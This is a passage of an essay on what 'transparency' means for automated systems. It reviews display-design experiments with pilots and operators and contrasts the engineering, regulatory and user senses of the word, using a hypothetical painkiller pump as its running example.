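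The explanations raised the aviators' workload (p = 0.002), though Vogl and colleagues had expected them to lower it. The aviators also understood and anticipated the situation better with the sparser display (p = 0.005). Explanations had no significant effect on trust, but the aviators trusted the program more when it asked before taking over. Vogl and colleagues recommend a sparse display by default, with more information only in particular phases of flight or on request.

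The experiment was small and its simulator basic, but the contrast with the vehicle task makes sense. In the vehicle task, the bars replaced arithmetic and people had nothing else to do while they read them, whereas the aviators had another panel to read while the circle kept drifting. Skraaning and colleagues likewise cite a 2009 simulator experiment as evidence that showing operators more about automation can overload them and distract them from their main tasks.

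One possible compromise is to let each person decide how much to see. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, in two studies with the vehicle task. Everyone worked with a sparse display, with a full one, and with a choice between the two for each mission. When they could choose, they used the full display in 41% of missions. They chose it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but no more often when more was at stake.

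Being able to choose the display did not make people more accurate than either fixed display did. In these two studies, the full display made people faster but no more accurate than the sparse one, so choosing well may not have been able to improve accuracy much. When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled all their experiments with this task, the full display improved accuracy and increased trust.

Choosing when to see the fuller display is also difficult because the display is most useful when the program is wrong, and people don't know beforehand when that will be. If the program makes a mistake in a mission that looks easy, they have no reason to ask for more.

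People may also be poor judges of how much help they need. *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2019) reports that operators did better when researchers assigned them a fixed level of automation than when they chose the level themselves. That study was about how much of the task the machine did, so it applies here only by analogy. Giving information on request, as Vogl and colleagues suggest, might still spare a busy pilot some work, but the two experiments give reason to doubt that it would make her decisions more accurate.

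### Explaining before and after the task

Christopher Miller, who designs and studies human interaction with automation, proposed in 2021 that designers move much of the explanation out of the task. A crew could learn how a machine reasons while planning a mission with it, and review what it did in a debriefing. The display would then need to show much less during the mission. Andrada and colleagues suggest something similar for a navigation app, which the driver would study at home.

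Pharmer and colleagues' other experiment comes closest to testing explanation beforehand. They taught 72 students that, under the rules of the sea, a ship avoiding a collision should normally turn right and pass behind the other vessel. Caskade sometimes advised turning left because that was safer or more efficient. In an earlier study, it had ignored the rule. This time it took the rule into account along with safety and efficiency, and the researchers told the students so in the instructions.

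The students followed 61% of its correct advice to turn left, compared with 48% in the earlier study, and 68% of its wrong advice, compared with 85%. A few sentences of instruction seemed to have produced both of the changes that disclosure is supposed to bring.

But this compares two separate studies, and the researchers did not assign people to them at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The program's calculations had changed as well as its explanation, which may have made its advice easier to accept. The paper also reports the earlier result inconsistently. Its introduction gives compliance with left-turn advice as 63%, which would mean there was no increase. The two figures may cover different sets of problems, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

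Explanation afterwards is hard to assess for another reason. In the experiments by Gegoff and colleagues and by Tatasciore and colleagues (2024), participants with sparse and full displays alike learned in a short debriefing after every mission whether the recommendation had been right. This may have taught them a good deal about when to doubt the program. A real operator may wait weeks to learn that a recommendation was wrong, or never find out.

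Like the training that Lyons suggested, planning and debriefing are good for teaching a crew about traits of a machine that change slowly, such as a tendency to miss bad weather. To notice during a mission that the program has missed the storm in front of them, the crew needs something on the screen, even if it is only a list of the hazards the program has counted.

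## Whether transparency is the right word

If a crew asks for a "transparent" program, the supplier could reasonably deliver one that shows them nothing. A crew that wants the program's hazards listed on the screen can write that in the contract, and the supplier will know what to build.

### One sentence, three signatures

Suppose a hospital is buying pumps that feed painkillers into a patient's vein. A controller in each pump slows the flow when a clip on the patient's finger detects low blood oxygen. The contract includes the sentence "The dose controller shall be transparent."

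The manufacturer's designer, the regulator's inspector and the ward nurse are all happy with the sentence's wording, but each understands it differently. The designer, who used to work on remote-controlled surgical arms, takes it to mean that nurses should be able to use the new pump like the old one without noticing the controller. Boeing's chief technical pilot meant roughly the same thing when he called MCAS transparent. The inspector takes it to mean that the pump must keep records for investigators. The nurse expects to see what the pump is doing and why.

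One night the clip slips off a patient's finger. The reading drops, the controller halves the flow, and the patient wakes up in pain. The designer left the controller off the screen, so the nurse suspects a blocked tube and spends twenty minutes looking for one. The next morning the inspector finds the false reading in the log almost at once. The pump has met the contract as the designer and the inspector understood it, but not as the nurse did.

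Skraaning and colleagues expect this problem in real projects. Designers trained in one discipline may not know how another uses the word "transparency", so they can misunderstand what a design is supposed to do, and then nobody can properly check whether it works as intended.

The two uses probably developed separately because each field needed a different part of the same image. *The ambivalence of transparency* (Prokopijević, 2026) traces the term to the Greek *diaphanês*. Aristotle thought that a transparent medium such as air or water both lets vision through and makes something appear. Engineers who build remote-controlled arms want the first part, since their machine stands between the hand and the task. People who study governments and companies want the second. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) reports that most discussion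 of transparency was about such organisations before it turned to technology. Human factors researchers, who study operators supervising a machine a little as voters supervise officials, also use the word in the second way.

Usage can also differ within a field. Skraaning and colleagues found that some researchers in explainable AI call a system transparent if it discloses its goals, workings and performance, while others reserve the word for glass-box models. The first group would call a large neural network transparent if it came with a good explanation, but the second would not.

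The word "opaque" can be just as misleading as "transparent". *Clarifying Transparency* (2015), a blog post on usability, quotes the philosopher Andy Clark, who would call a home computer opaque if it kept crashing, even if he fully understood it.

### Seeing without knowing

Some complaints about the word would remain even if everyone adopted the seeing-into sense. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) object that people sometimes treat being able to see a system as the same as knowing how it works and being able to govern it. The experiments with flat prices and the 6502 chip support the distinction between seeing and knowing, since people had the formula or the wiring in full view and still missed what mattered.

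Murray-Rust and colleagues draw two more criticisms from the article. The ideal of transparency assumes that a system will not change while people look at it, and that they have power over the system, when often the system has power over them.

A parking fine shows how these problems combine. Suppose a camera correctly reads the number plate of a driver with a disabled permit, but the council's list of permits is a week out of date. A clerk has ten seconds to check each case. The driver could have an expert examine every weight in the network that reads number plates, and the expert would find nothing wrong, because the error is in the list. By the time she appeals, the council may have updated the list and overwritten the old one. Even if she proves the mistake, she has to pay unless somebody has the authority to cancel the fine and a duty to hear her.

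Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across a system, at how its people, data and institutions affect one another. That is good advice for the driver, but to follow it she has to look into several things, such as the permit list, the date of its last update and the clerk's instructions. The objection is therefore a strong argument against inspecting only one component or treating disclosure as a remedy in itself, but it doesn't show that she could do without disclosure.

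How far someone has to look also depends on what they are trying to do. At three in the morning, the nurse needs the reading from the finger clip and doesn't need the history of the hospital's purchasing decisions, though a coroner might need both.

Murray-Rust and colleagues use a distinction from the researcher David Heald that addresses part of the problem while keeping the word "transparency". Transparency is nominal if the information is available, and effective only if its audience can understand and use it. If the nurse had a right to request the pump's log, the pump was nominally transparent to her all night.

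### What clear glass leaves out

*Peering into Transparency* (Christensen and Cheney, 2015) argues that when organisations treat transparency as supplying information, they rely on a "purified" idea of communication, in which messages arrive without inaccuracy or misrepresentation. It argues that the pursuit of openness then produces new kinds of opacity.

Flyverbom (2016), in *Transparency*, explains that somebody has to select what to disclose, that disclosure makes some people visible to others but not the reverse, and that the audience has to interpret what it gets. Google's Transparency Reports, for example, disclose governments' requests to remove information, but Flyverbom argues that they can draw attention away from the role of Google and the rest of the industry. Such a report could give readers a one-sided view even if every figure in it were accurate.

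The philosopher Emmanuel Alloa, who edited *This Obscure Thing Called Transparency* (2022), finds the image paradoxical because truly transparent glass would in effect cancel its own material existence. Prokopijević quotes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who calls transparency "a special form of darkness" because people stop perceiving a medium that is entirely clear. This can be dangerous in a control room. Flyverbom warns of operators who can't tell the signals on a panel from the state of the plant, a mistake that the valve light at Three Mile Island made easy.

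Real windows are less misleading than ideal ones because people can easily tell what they don't show. Prokopijević describes how Georgia built police stations with glass fronts in 2009 to combat corruption. A passer-by could see officers at their desks, but nobody would suppose that the glass revealed their phone calls or bank accounts. It is harder to tell what a computer display leaves out.

The image of glass may also have less influence than its critics think. *Transparency in Postwar France* argues that the optical meaning has never been the dominant one, and that the notion was used as early as Plato to ask about the purity of the soul. But a pure soul has much the same appeal as clean glass, because nothing gets in the way in either, so Christensen and Cheney's criticism still largely applies to the older meaning.

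A better reply is that people need someone to select what they see. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, retells a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which cartographers make a map as large as their empire, and later generations find it useless. A pump that displayed every voltage in its circuits would be just as useless to the nurse. Selection does harm when readers don't know who chose or what is missing, or when whoever chose had a reason to hide something. Flyverbom himself says he isn't calling for less transparency.

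*Through the Looking-Glass* (Cortiñas-Lorenzo, Lindley and colleagues, 2024) would replace the window with a distorting mirror. The paper is about software that searches a company's documents to infer who knows about what. An engineer who answers her colleagues' questions in the corridor leaves few documents, so the software may present her as knowing little, and she might come to doubt herself. The mirror is a useful warning that what the software shows may be wrong, but it doesn't help anyone check a particular result.

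### What is inside the black box

People who ask for transparency often say they want to open a black box. Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, argue that this metaphor carries two assumptions: that whatever is politically important about an algorithm is hidden inside it, and that the algorithm is a self-contained thing that acts on people from outside.

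Longo and Kudina call the first assumption a category mistake, a term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In his example, a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges and libraries and then asks to see the university, as if it were one more building. Longo and Kudina think it is a similar mistake to expect to find an algorithm's political meaning in its source code. The public may learn nothing from published code, and people can learn to deal with an algorithm without seeing its code. Ride-hailing drivers, for instance, have developed tactics for exploiting surge pricing without access to Uber's program.

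The drivers show that people can judge a machine and respond to it without full disclosure. But they wouldn't learn from their tactics whether the program offered some drivers less than others for the same trip. To find that out, somebody would have to compare many drivers' records or read the program.

Sometimes the political choice is in the code. If a bank's program subtracts two points from the scores of applicants in certain postcodes, those applicants would want to challenge that rule, but they can't if they don't know it exists. Longo and Kudina claim only that technical disclosure and political meaning don't guarantee each other, which is compatible with this example. But their advice to study how the public responds to algorithms "rather than demanding to open up the black box" goes further than their argument supports.

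Complaints about sealed machines are also much older than computing. *The Black Box, Animated Idols, and Racialization* (2026) finds both the machines and criticism of them in the medieval Mediterranean.

Demichelis asks what people mean when they say they don't understand an algorithm. He remembers teachers asking him, "What is it that you don't understand?" He couldn't answer, because he didn't understand enough to know what he was missing. People who look inside a neural network are in the same position. They can read that a unit has the value 0.42, but the number doesn't stand for anything they could name.

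His explanation comes from the philosophy of language. W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean the rabbit, its ears or an animal in that posture, and the linguist can't tell which from the pointing alone. In the same way, a network trained only on images of wolves in snow may apply the label "wolf" to the snow. Demichelis concludes that nobody will be able to state a network's rules completely, and that people should give up hope of total transparency and settle for partial interpretations.

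The wolf example is more encouraging than his conclusion. LIME, one of the methods he describes, estimates which parts of a picture led to the network's answer. If it marks the snow, a person can see that the network is relying on the wrong thing. This is far from a complete account of the network, but it answers the question someone sorting photographs of wolves would ask.

People who say "I don't understand" about a machine may also mean that they don't know whom it benefits, rather than how it works. Demichelis cites Fabio Paglieri, who is surprised that researchers pay so little attention to who gains from an AI system. The householders who wondered whom an automated home was working for were asking the same question.

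### Other words

Skraaning and colleagues prefer the term "apparency" for transparency that lets users see into a machine. They credit it to Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on remote-controlled machines for undersea work. The term avoids confusion with the opposite sense of transparency, since nobody would describe a machine that users never notice as apparent.

But the word doesn't specify to whom the pump should be apparent, so the inspector and the nurse could still have disagreed. In ordinary English, "apparent" can also mean "seeming", as in the apparent cause of an accident, which is often not the real one. Skraaning and colleagues point out that being able to see a machine's workings does not mean being able to control them. The word has not caught on much even with them, and they still write "seeing-into transparency" through most of the report that recommends the alternative.

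Their translucent box, which offers a simplified rationale, avoids the false choice between seeing everything and seeing nothing, but it leaves unclear what the operator does see. Frosted glass blurs everything behind it equally, whereas a simplified rationale may present one reason sharply and omit another, or give a reason that played no part in the machine's decision.

In 2020, Skraaning and colleagues found no explicit design method for translucent automation and suggested borrowing from relationships such as that between a horse and its rider. With long practice, a rider can learn a good deal from the horse's ears without knowing how its brain works. A machine's signals, unlike the horse's ears, may be designed to reassure the user.

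"Social translucence", a term Thomas Erickson and Wendy Kellogg introduced in 2000 for software that groups use together, sounds similar but concerns what people can see of one another. One of their examples is a door that tended to hit people on the other side. A sign asking people to open it slowly did not work well, but a window would. Someone about to push the door could see a person behind it, and each would know the other had seen them, so carelessness would be hard to excuse.

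Social translucence does not assume that looking goes only one way, from a viewer to a machine. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe Turkopticon, a tool that let people who did small jobs through Amazon's Mechanical Turk warn one another about bad clients. Amazon's platform kept them from sharing such information. A socially translucent pump might show the nurse that a doctor had changed its oxygen limit from another floor, but not necessarily why the controller had halved the flow.

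Designers could also replace the general term with a separate word for each thing they want. *Clarifying Transparency* quotes Woods and Sarter, who use "observability" for the work of extracting meaning from data, rather than the mere presence of data in the system.

| Word | What the pump would have to do | Confusion it removes | Confusion it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observability | Let the nurse work out from the screen that a low reading slowed the flow | Between data that exist and data she can use | Control engineers call a system observable if its internal state can be calculated from its outputs, even if no nurse could do it |
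| Explainability | Give a reason for each change of dose | Between showing what happened and saying why | Whether the reason is the real one, and who has to understand it |
| Predictability | Let the nurse say what will happen if the reading stays low | Between knowing what the pump did and knowing what it will do | Whether she knows why: a pump that stopped every midnight would be predictable |

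Even these narrower words have rival definitions. Demichelis reserves "explainability" for complete, unambiguous accounts and uses "interpretability" for the partial ones that people can get from a neural network. Many computer scientists do nearly the opposite, calling glass-box models "interpretable" and using "explaining" for other models.

### The case for keeping the word

"Transparency" is already in the EU's AI Act and the title of IEEE 7001. Engineers who replaced it would have to keep translating between their new word and the legal one, which could cause misunderstandings. The word is also familiar to the public, so a patient who has never heard of observability can ask for a transparent pump and be listened to. Christensen and Cheney criticize transparency, but they also see in the word a growing demand for insight, accountability and participation, and think pursuing it could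 broaden democratic practice.

The legal scholar Ida Koivisto sees a risk in this breadth. She argues that transparency increasingly works as an ambiguous norm that the law does not clearly define. Because such a norm leaves so much open, people can unite behind it, but a company can also claim to satisfy it while disclosing very little.

Adding a qualifier helps only if it rules something out. Murray-Rust and colleagues propose "meaningful transparency", which has to be technically possible, connect with people's lives and enable them to act. Their definition would exclude the pump's log, since the nurse could do nothing with it that night. But the word "meaningful" alone would not have stopped any of the three from signing the contract, because each already thought their own version was meaningful. "Seeing-into transparency" would have alerted only the designer. All three would have discovered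 their disagreement only if the contract had also named who should see what, and when.

The hospital can therefore reasonably keep the word for the public demand and the chapter heading, provided that nobody has to build or test anything from the word alone. Under the heading "Transparency", it could require that nurses be able to set the new pump with the same keys as the old one, and that the pump store every dose change with the readings that prompted it. It could also require the screen to show, within five seconds of any change, the new rate, the reading that prompted it and what the pump will do if that reading persists. One pump can meet all three requirements, and a tester can check the last by pulling the clip off a finger and watching the screen.
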